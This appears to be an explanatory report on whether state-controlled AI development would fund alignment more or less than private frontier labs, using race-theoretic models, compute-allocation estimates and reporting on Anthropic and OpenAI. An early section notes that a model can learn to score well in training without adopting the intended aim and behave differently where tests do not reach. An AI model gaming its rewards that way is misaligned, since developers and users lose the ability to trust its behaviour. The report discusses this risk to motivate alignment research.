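# Whether nationalized AI development would spend more or less on alignment than private labs

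## What is being compared: state control, private control and alignment spending

A small number of private companies build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Each of these frontier developers (organizations working at or near the highest level of capability) decides how much money, computing power and staff time to put into making systems more capable and how much to put into alignment, which means making them behave as intended. Nationalization would give that decision to a government, and it is far from obvious whether a government would put more or less into alignment than companies do. No government appears to have nationalized a frontier developer yet, so the evidence is indirect and comes from economic models of racing developers, spending figures, and the history of state projects in other dangerous technologies.

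### Alignment, AI research labor and the window

Alignment is research and engineering meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, including when nobody is watching. Unobserved behavior is the hard part, because developers train a model largely by rewarding outputs that score well, and a model can learn to score well without learning the intended aim. The difference may appear only later, in situations the tests didn't cover. Alignment researchers therefore build tests that are harder to pass without the intended aim, look for training methods that teach that aim more reliably, and study models' internals to work out what they are computing, which is called interpretability. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. The two partly overlap, since a model that follows instructions better is also a better product, but a developer still has to choose how much of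 each to fund.

AI systems now do part of this research themselves. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, attributes much of the recent pace of progress to advanced models helping to build their successors. A company can move running copies of a model to a different problem the same afternoon, whereas it cannot easily turn a hundred chip engineers into alignment researchers. The main limit is computing power, because every running copy occupies chips. Another limit is the time people need to check the results. Whoever allocates the chips therefore strongly influences how much alignment research happens.

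That allocation matters most during the window, the period in which AI systems are useful for alignment research but not yet catastrophically dangerous. AI labor adds little before this period, and afterward developers would be running systems that could do enormous damage if the earlier alignment work had fallen short. Nobody knows how long the window is or whether it has a clear beginning and end. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came close to describing it in a September essay quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). He wrote that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability, and they spent the time on alignment, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. This is one executive's judgment about the value of extra time, not an estimate of how much time there is.

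In the interview that Huamani reports, Amodei said AI assistance would let his company drive at 200 miles an hour, but the company might hold itself to 90 and use the surplus to build the model in the right way. That surplus would be largely AI research labor, and today the company alone decides where such labor goes.

### Four ways a state could take control

The mildest route is soft nationalization, in which government control over AI companies grows through contracts, reviews and legal powers while the owners stay the same. The tools include monitoring inside the labs, limits on large training runs, rules on who may buy computing power, security clearances for staff and classification of research. The argument for expecting this route is that a government that mainly cares about cyberweapons and keeping technology from rivals can get the control it wants without buying companies worth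 a trillion dollars or more and facing the lawsuits that would follow. The counterargument is that these obstacles would deter a government only in normal times. If it were convinced that AI systems would soon far exceed human abilities, it would get around them or acquire so many powers that its control would be indistinguishable from ownership.

Under mild soft control, officials can forbid a training run but cannot set research priorities. The company may then use the idle chips to serve customers instead of for alignment research. The state begins to choose the research only under strong soft control, where a contract or an order specifies what the computing power is for.

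A public stake makes the public a part owner of a company. (Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this "soft" nationalization, which can confuse readers who know the term's other meaning.) Its effect depends almost entirely on the votes that come with the shares. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes placing a holding of a few percent in a separate public fund, with votes capped or suspended and no power to direct what models produce. Citizens would share the profits, and officials would, by design, have no say over research. The 5 percent government stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed, described in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), would also be too small to give the government control by itself.

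A "golden share" is stronger because it carries a veto over certain decisions. The US government has one in U.S. Steel and, according to the R Street Institute essay, used it to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for golden shares that would let governments step in when AI threatens public safety. A government could use a veto to block a release, but not to order interpretability research. It would need control of the board to do that. At Anthropic, even a very large share purchase would not win a shareholder vote, since the founders hold 50.1 percent of the voting power.

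Under a contractor-run model, the government pays for a single frontier AI project, and companies or universities employ the researchers. The government sets the priorities because it writes the contract, but the contractor's staff will usually know better than officials what is feasible. In a widely read 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted an American effort modeled on the Manhattan Project.

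Full ownership removes the contractor's separate interests. The labs become public agencies, and the government can set their budgets line by line. In the sense that matters for alignment, nationalization means government ownership of a developer or enough control to set its research priorities. Contractor-run projects and full ownership both qualify, but passive stakes do not, and soft nationalization qualifies only once it gives the government that much control.

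### Who controls the developers now

Private control also takes several legal forms. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a share offering. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the company's seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders back them.

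OpenAI remains unlisted, and Stephan (2026) reports in *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf* that the company has moved its listing to the first half of 2027. The other large American developers belong to listed companies: Google DeepMind to Alphabet, xAI to SpaceX, and Meta's lab to Meta. Ownership also overlaps between developers. International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals* puts Alphabet's stake in Anthropic at about 13.7 percent and Amazon's at about 14.7 percent.

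The US government owns stakes in many companies but, as far as the public record shows, in none of these developers. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, which takes its count from the Cato Institute, lists chipmakers, a steelmaker and minerals companies among the holdings. The largest investment, roughly 10 percent of Intel, came without a board seat. When TIME asked President Trump whether the government would also invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

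Federal law does not control the companies' research budgets. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, and that two September bills, which would pause advanced development until a new Department of AI had written safety rules, have not become law. The developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. By the end of November, several were asking for binding rules, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. Amodei suggested that the government have authority to block training, and that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Both measures would restrain capability research for a time, but neither would require anyone to spend that time on alignment.

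### A larger share, a larger total, or more useful work

Saying that a state would "spend more on alignment" can mean that it would give alignment a larger share of its research resources, put more into alignment in absolute terms, or end up knowing more about how to align AI systems. Some of these can be true while others are false, and people often misunderstand each other because they have different meanings in mind.

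A little notation keeps them apart. Let R be a developer's total resources for research: money, computing power and labor. Let a be the alignment share, the fraction of R that goes to alignment. Let q be productivity, the amount of useful alignment knowledge that one unit of alignment spending yields. Then

effective alignment effort = R × a × q.

If a company has 100 units of resources and spends 10% of them on alignment, it spends 10 units. A state project with 300 units that spends 5% on alignment would spend 15, which is more in total but a smaller share of its resources.

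| | R | a | q | R × a | R × a × q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 100 | 10% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| State project, as productive | 300 | 5% | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| State project, half as productive | 300 | 5% | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 |

In both cases, the state project spends a smaller share of its budget on alignment than the company does, but a larger total amount. It achieves more only if q, its productivity relative to the company's, is above two-thirds. A project could plausibly fall below that level because of secrecy, a loss of experienced staff, or a choice of research topics that suits the armed forces but teaches little about alignment in general.

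The source of the 300 units also matters. If the state got them by merging three companies of 100 units each, the project should be compared with all three, which together produced 30 units of alignment effort. The merged project produces less than that even at full productivity. However, three rivals that don't share findings may solve the same problem three times, so their combined 30 probably overstates what they learn. If the 300 units are new public money and the companies keep operating alongside the project, the state's contribution adds to theirs.

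The window complicates the sum further, because R × a × q is effort per year and the number of years is not fixed. Suppose a given amount of capability research, K, separates the opening of the window from its close. A developer that puts (1 − a) × R into capability research each year gets through the window in K / ((1 − a) × R) years. Multiplying that by its yearly alignment effort gives the alignment work it completes in time:

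K × q × a / (1 − a).

R cancels out because a bigger developer does more alignment research per year but has proportionally fewer years to do it in. If K is 180 units, the company in the table takes two years and completes 20 units of alignment work. The state project, even at full productivity, takes under eight months and completes about 9.5 units, although it does more alignment work per year.

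This deliberately simple calculation holds only if the developer's own research closes the window. The developer's size matters again if a rival's progress determines when the window closes, or if the developer can stop capability work just before the window would close and turn all its AI research labor to alignment. Much of the disagreement about state control is about which of these situations a state project would be in.

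### The public argument in 2026

The best-known arguments over nationalization in 2026 were mainly about money rather than alignment. In June, Trump spoke of making the AI companies "a partnership in this revolution". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, compared this remark with Senator Bernie Sanders's support for public ownership. Sanders had proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies.

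The fullest plan came in August from the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the two companies may never make a sustainable profit, and that the government should take them over if investors abandon them. Congress would oversee the research side as it does the national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the data centers like water or power utilities. The condition has not been met for Anthropic, which found plenty of investors three months later.

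The plan would lower R by limiting training runs according to their public costs and benefits. It might lower q by paying researchers on civil-service terms and letting dissatisfied ones leave. It would also turn the labs away from pursuing human-level general AI, which would delay the end of the window. The plan gives no figure for a. Its claim that public models could be "aligned to democratic values" is about whose values a model should serve, and a lab can fully settle that question without knowing how to make the model serve those values reliably.

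Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants the government to take AI companies without compensation. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and treats its ownership as a question of sovereignty. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. He cites AI researchers' own fears of human extinction as a reason to take the technology from its owners, but that reason alone does not determine what the new owner would fund.

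Thierer made the opposite case in June. He argued that government ownership would replace competition with political favor, weaken the United States against foreign rivals and give officials a means of censorship. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, responds to two economists who wanted parts of the industry nationalized, and likewise prefers that the state regulate AI rather than own it. If Thierer is right about innovation, the effect on alignment is unclear. State control would slow capability research, which would leave more time for alignment work, but the same bureaucracy would presumably slow alignment research too.

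Two lab leaders who stand to lose a lot from nationalization have been less hostile to it than might be expected. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He added that he did not know, and Futurism also quotes him as saying that it did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS in September that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, and that he would rather see some joint oversight by democracies, in an exchange reproduced in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. More alignment spending would not meet his objection, because an aligned system does what its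 developer intends, and under nationalization the developer would be the government he is worried about.

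## How a developer divides its effort between capability and safety

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of how AI developers trade safety against speed. In these models, an owner's choice depends less on its intentions than on its circumstances: how many rivals it has, how much it minds losing to them, how far ahead it is, how much it values its customers, and how much of the harm from a disaster it counts as its own. Nationalization would change most of these, but not all in the same direction. "Safety" in the models means any precaution that lowers the chance of disaster but slows development. Alignment research is the main example, so the safety level a developer chooses is a rough stand-in for its alignment share, a.

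### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The outcome depends only on the winner's s, which is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

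A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one just by dropping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think µ depends mostly on the technology, so a new owner probably wouldn't change it.

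Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They are then all in the same position and choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its own win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so turning a loss into a win gains it s × e. The benefit of the cut is therefore ε × se/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. That costs it ε/n. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its safety level, the benefit equals the cost:

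s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

Doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the safety level. With more teams, each is less likely to win. A team with one chance in ten of winning suffers from its own carelessness only one time in ten, so it has less reason to take care than a team with an even chance. Enmity increases the benefit of carelessness, because a team that hates losing gains more from each extra chance of winning.

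Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take fewer precautions to make up for their lack of skill. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead, Δ, over the runner-up. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to set its own safety level Δ lower, which would make winning worth s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore won't try to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e.

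With two teams, µ = 1 and maximum enmity, the formulas give a 50% probability of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, and 67% if teams know only their own or know everyone's. At an enmity of 0.5, the probability is 0% if nobody knows any capabilities, 56% if teams know only their own, and 42% if they know everyone's. Ignorance is always safest in the model, but at low enmity full publicity can be safer than private knowledge. A state project could hide its progress from rivals through classification, but it could also learn more about theirs from intelligence agencies. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other, which matters if they need an agreement.

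### When a merger makes the race safer

The formulas allow a rough test of nationalization. Suppose there are three domestic companies and one foreign developer, with µ = 0.6 and an enmity of 0.4 between all of them. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity. If nobody knows any capabilities, each team chooses s = 0.6/(0.4 × 4) = 0.375, and the probability of disaster is 62.5%.

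If a government then merges the three companies into one state project, two teams remain. If enmity stays at 0.4, the safety level doubles to 0.75 and the probability of disaster falls to 25%. But if the race becomes a contest between two governments and enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the probability of disaster rises to 70%, higher than before the merger.

Since s depends on e × n, halving the number of teams raises the safety level as long as enmity less than doubles. When m domestic companies face one foreign rival, merging them into one raises safety if the new enmity is below (m + 1)/2 times the old one. Merging five companies therefore raises safety if enmity less than triples, but merging two does so only if enmity rises by less than half.

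The same merger gives these probabilities of disaster under different assumptions about knowledge:

| What the teams know | Three companies and a foreign rival, e = 0.4 | State project and a foreign rival, e = 0.4 | State project and a foreign rival, e = 1 | Enmity at which the merger changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 62.5% | 25% | 70% | 0.80 |
| Only their own | 78% | 71% | 80% | 0.83 |
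| Everyone's | 70% | 52% | 80% | 0.67 |

In this example, the merger lowers the risk at low enmity and raises it at high enmity, regardless of what the teams know. But the same merger can more than halve the risk when the teams know nothing and lower it by only 7 percentage points when each team knows its own strength.

A merger can also raise average enmity without changing anyone's attitude. Suppose a domestic company has two domestic rivals, toward which its enmity is 0.2 each, and one foreign rival, toward which it is 0.8. Its average enmity is 0.4. After the domestic companies merge, only the foreign rival is left, so the average rises to 0.8 and the whole benefit of having fewer teams disappears. This is an approximation, because Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention unequal enmities only as a possible refinement. Still, it suggests that a merger is likely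 to raise average enmity even if officials are no more hostile than executives. Whether they are more hostile has to be judged from the history of rivalry between states.

The effect of a merger on safety depends on who is in second place, which the averages in the table don't show. Suppose all capabilities are public, and the best domestic company is 0.1 ahead of another domestic company and 0.3 ahead of the foreign developer. With an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Merging the two domestic companies increases the lead to 0.3 and the safety level to 0.75. Even at maximum enmity, the safety level would be 0.3, still slightly above 0.25. But if the foreign developer were only 0.1 behind, the merger would not change the lead unless pooling staff and chips made the project more capable. If the lead stayed at 0.1, maximum enmity would cut the safety level from 0.25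 to 0.1.

The enmity in that last calculation is the runner-up's, because the leader cuts precautions only as far as it must to discourage the runner-up from chasing it. A calm and cautious state project would therefore still have to cut precautions if its foreign rival were desperate not to lose, even if the project had promised caution at home.

In the race model, teams choose their precautions once. But real alignment research builds up knowledge over months and years, and a developer can use that knowledge on every later system. To study the window when AI systems can do much of this research, we need a model in which both capability and safety knowledge grow over time.

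### Customers, capability research and safety on the same chips

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, provides such a model. A lab divides its computing power among capability research (50% in the reference case), safety research (5%) and serving customers (45%). The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With the reference shares, this period lasts 18 months. The takeoff period resembles the window, except that the danger of losing control over AI is present throughout and grows as capability rises.

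In each month the hazard, or the rate at which a catastrophe happens if none has happened so far, is

(h + k × pace) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger from using a model of the current capability, k is the danger from training a stronger one, S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. Slower research spreads the training danger over more months without adding to it, but it lengthens exposure to models already in use. It also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before the most dangerous systems arrive. In the baseline, a year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been.

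Extra safety compute has strongly diminishing returns. Half of the learning at the reference share needs no dedicated compute, because the lab also learns in other ways, such as by watching its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. In the formula for effective alignment effort, R × a × q, this means that productivity q falls as the safety share a rises.

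Slowing down also adds less time than the simple formula K / ((1 − a) × R) predicts. Halving capability research doubles the window in that formula, but lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months in Gan's model. This is because the pace of research in the model depends on the square root of the compute it gets, and the lab's compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

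Extra compute for safety research can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay any capability, but they get less service until the takeoff period ends. Taking it from capability research delays all the benefits of a finished system, but gives safety knowledge more time to grow. At the allocation where Gan compares the two, the reduction in hazard is 25% larger when a unit of compute comes from capability research than when it comes from customers. Taking it from capability research may also hurt customers more, because they have to wait longer for the finished system.

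Delaying capability research deprives customers of more service if most of the research chips could serve them as soon as the research ends. Gan's threshold is the point where customers would get 63.5% of all compute after completion. Above it, taking compute from customers removes more hazard per unit of lost service than taking it from capability research, and below it the reverse is true. If customers would get 95%, which is everything except the 5% for safety, the extra compute should come from them. If they would stay at 45%, the lab should slow capability research too.

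The threshold isn't very stable. It passes 95% if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, because a lab doing that much research loses little time by giving up a small part of it. Gan finds that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. That 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

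Gan's main results assume that customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18-month takeoff, or about two months of average service, to fund safety. If the lab uses this budget to keep safety's share of compute constant, the share rises from 5% to 14.8% and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Spending the same budget early works better, because safety knowledge gained early protects against all the later danger and early chips are worth less to customers. The best schedule starts with over a third of compute in safety and returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint, about 15 months into the takeoff. This cuts the probability of catastrophe to 51%. If the probability would otherwise be 25%, the schedule reduces it to 14%.

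Allowing the lab to slow capability research as well adds less than one percentage point at this budget. With larger sacrifices by customers, it adds much more:

| Services that customers give up | Risk if customers fund all extra safety | Risk if the lab can also slow capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 50–51% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 28–34% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 15–21% |

The ranges depend on how much of the research compute could serve customers after completion. All rows start from a 75% probability at full speed.

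The larger safety budgets are the most relevant to nationalization. A company depends on revenue from its customers and can't easily take most of their service away. A government that owned the lab could, at least if it cared more about security than revenue. But even in the most extreme case, taking compute only from customers would leave a 30% risk, so the government would also have to slow capability research, which is hard to do with a foreign rival.

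None of these percentages is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same group judged that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Modeling that regime as a 12-month pause at the start is Gan's own choice, and he sets the productivity of safety research to match. If productivity is less than about a sixth of what he assumes, slower research raises the hazard, because the lab spends longer with dangerous systems and learns little. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists. In a test where the danger continues, a lab with the 11.5% budget still faces a 99% probability of catastrophe.

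The model's largest gap for this report is that it contains only one lab, with no aims of its own. A regulator chooses the allocation, can see how the lab uses its chips and can enforce its choice. The model represents rivals only through a deadline, which allows no capability to arrive more than 12 months late. The results show what an owner could achieve if it wanted to minimize risk, but they don't predict what a company or a government would want.

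### Adding rivals and harm to others

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts several competing labs into the same takeoff model, each choosing its own pace. Slowing down by a month lowers the hazard for everyone, and Gan works out how large this reduction must be before a lab accepts the delay. For N equal labs, the hurdle per month is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

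Here r is the rate at which labs discount later profits, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning commercial leadership, and π is the value of that leadership as a share of the labs' total potential gains. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab counts only 1/N of the hazard it adds by moving faster but gets the full benefit of finishing early.

With three labs, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary discounting, 0.5 from uncounted harm, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. If a common rule bound all three labs, the hurdle would be 0.25%. Racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe, while under a common rule it would take 69 months and the probability would be 6%.

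The contest looks dominant partly because Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research and then chose κ to match. The contest's share of the gap between the two probabilities also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes about 91% of the gap, but removing it after making each lab count all the harm from its own research closes only 39%. The contest and the harm that labs ignore multiply each other's effects, so a new owner who changed either one would slow the race considerably.

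Having fewer labs changes both. The probability of catastrophe is 81% with four racing labs and 53% with two. Merging three domestic companies that face one foreign lab would reduce the number of racers from four to two, and a state project with no rival would choose the slow pace of the common rule. As in the race between teams, there is a break-even point. By Gan's formula, the merged project's hurdle stays below the companies' unless a month's head start becomes more than about 2.25 times as decisive. Officials could well believe that they had passed this point, because a head start may be less decisive in a commercial market, where customers can switch to a later model, than in a military contest.

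The strongest argument for state control in these models is that a government could count more of the harm from a catastrophe than a company does. In Gan's model, a lab loses only its own stake if a catastrophe happens, and even the common rule leaves out losses to everyone else. A government that counted its citizens' lives would accept more delay than any company in the model. It would still have little reason to count harm in other countries, and officials may discount the future more steeply than investors if an election is close.

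A larger alignment share doesn't help much if the race continues. Gan holds the safety share at 5% in the main calculations, then forces every lab to raise it to 25%. The labs respond by moving compute from customers to capability research, raising that share from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the same safety share would reduce it to 4%. This is a reason for caution about proposals for a legal minimum safety share, and about judging a state project by its alignment budget alone.

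*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too, according to the university's account of the work (UChicago Harris, 2026). A government project that put safety first could have the same effect on private developers. In the race between teams, by contrast, a project with the same aims as the others is just one more rival. Public entry helps only if the project really has different priorities and others believe it does.

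Gan is less optimistic about what one lab's restraint achieves. Rivals slow down if the prize is large enough compared with what labs keep anyway, and speed up if it isn't. The threshold is N(N − 2) times what labs keep anyway, where N is the number of labs, so it is zero when there are only two. A single foreign rival would therefore slow down at least a little in response to a small act of restraint, provided it could see that restraint. Gan also summarizes a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Secrecy has the opposite effect in the race between teams, where nobody can make a deal.

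Nationalization might also bring new money. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect of extra resources depends on the number of competitors. More resources per firm always speed up development. They can also lower the risk if there are fewer than a critical number of firms, since a firm with more to spend can fund safety as well as speed. Above that number, more resources raise the risk, and firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off, because a disaster caused by another firm would hit them anyway. A state that merged its companies before increasing the budget might therefore get a safer result than one that subsidized all of them.

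Gan's numbers show that ownership alone does little to determine the risk of catastrophe. A state project that stopped serving customers would free 45% of its compute. If it moved nearly all of that compute to safety research, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 31%. If it moved all of it to capability research, the takeoff period would shrink to under 15 months and the probability of catastrophe would rise to 81%. The variables below influence which choice an owner makes.

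| Variable | Effect on safety when it rises | What nationalization would change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rivals | Lowers it, since each developer counts less of the risk it creates | Falls if the state merges domestic companies; rises if a public project joins them |
| Enmity | Lowers it, since losing hurts more | Probably rises, because the remaining rival is foreign |
| Lead | Raises it, since the runner-up is less tempted to chase | Rises if the runner-up was a domestic company, or if pooling makes the project more capable |
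| Knowledge of rivals' progress | Lowers it without an agreement; may raise it with one | Classification reduces it; intelligence work increases it |
| Value placed on customers | Limits the compute that safety can take from them | Probably falls, but the freed compute can also go to capability research |
| Share of the harm that the owner bears | Raises it | Rises for harm at home if officials count citizens' losses; changes little for harm abroad |

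## What companies and governments spend on alignment now

Gan's takeoff model starts with a lab that gives 5% of all its computing power to safety research. The best real figure is close to that. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research compute to safety, or roughly 4% of all its compute. A state project with the same resources would have to exceed that share to do more than the company it replaced. This threshold is rough because Anthropic measured the figure itself and "safety" covers more than alignment. Much less is public about the other frontier developers. Governments mostly fund testing and outside research, so their budgets are little guide to what they would do if they owned a lab.

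### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was 12%. The figures come from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post Anthropic published on 17 September. Anthropic called both figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted the compute as capability work.

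The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing allows an estimate of that share's cost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that in the first half of 2026 the company spent at least $5.93 billion of its $8.95 billion in compute spending on training, research and internal use. Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $356 million, or 4% of all compute spending. Over a full year that would be roughly $700 million. The estimate assumes that the week in July was typical and that "internal use" is mostly research, and it leaves out salaries.

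The revenue Anthropic gives up by using compute for alignment may exceed what it pays for that compute. The company told investors that customers want more compute than it has, and in the same six months it earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving them. Extra capacity might earn less than this average, but the figure suggests that chips are much scarcer than money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi puts the company's funds at $131 billion. A government grant for alignment would therefore do little about the chip shortage. The government would have to supply chips or order the company to reassign some.

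A cautious owner might spend far more than 4% on safety. In Gan's model, risk fell when the safety share was a constant 14.8%, nearly four times Anthropic's share, or when it started at over a third, more than eight times Anthropic's. These results depend on guesses about how productive safety research is, but they suggest that a state project could spend a much larger share on safety than the companies do, if the government chose to.

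A state project would also have to keep up with the growth of private research. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's compute spending on training, research and internal use rose from $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5.93 billion a year later. At a constant 6% share, safety compute would have risen from $72 million to $356 million without anyone deciding to give safety a higher priority. Legislatures usually set budgets once a year, but if that growth continued, a fixed public budget twice the size of the company's would fall behind in a little over five months.

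The 12% figure is the more relevant one for the window, since it concerns AI research labor. It also allows a small inference about everything else. Let f be the fraction of research compute that AI-led research uses, and y the safety share of the remaining compute. Then

0.12 × f + y × (1 − f) = 0.06.

The safety share of the research that AI systems didn't lead can't be negative, so AI-led research used at most half of the research compute. If it used a quarter, the safety share of the other research was 4%, a third of the share in AI-led research. Anthropic may be steering its AI labor toward safety on purpose. But the difference could also arise because people lead the large training runs, which use enormous amounts of compute and count as capability research. That would lower the safety share of the research that AI systems don't lead.

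Compute figures also miss part of the safety effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes Anthropic's point that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. For example, interpretability researchers can spend weeks thinking about a model that takes minutes to run. A dollar figure that included salaries would help, but The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus disclosed no amount for safety research. The company did say in the prospectus that the returns on safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

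Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate on slowing down. The 6% is therefore what one company chose while racing others, and a government could change it without taking over any company, by setting a common rule for developers on how fast they develop AI. A fair test of nationalization would compare a state project with both regulated companies and the companies as they are now.

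### OpenAI's pledge and its monitoring costs

OpenAI once promised far more than 6%. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune (2024), citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI never delivered this. Executives turned down the team's requests for compute. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but it lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

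Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk because the pledge covered a fixed amount of compute. If a company's total compute doubles every year, an amount that starts as 20% of the total falls to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. A percentage of current compute, like the one Anthropic reported, doesn't have this problem.

The executives who refused the team's requests were also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's research, so every chip they gave to alignment was taken from other work they wanted done. Public ownership could help if the law set aside money for alignment and an outside auditor checked the spending. But a legislature would probably appropriate dollars for a program, and managers inside the project would still decide each week whose jobs ran on the chips, so they could deny an alignment team chips in the same way.

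The only outside headcount also dates from that period. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. This is one former employee's count, but the decline is probably real, since many of the departures were public. The count doesn't measure how much safety work other teams were doing.

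OpenAI's recent reorganizations have made such counts even harder. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company merged safety and research under a new vice president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The company also reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* says that senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Merging safety into research might bring safety work into every project, or it might lead researchers to drop that work to meet deadlines, but in both cases the number of people in a safety department would fall to zero.

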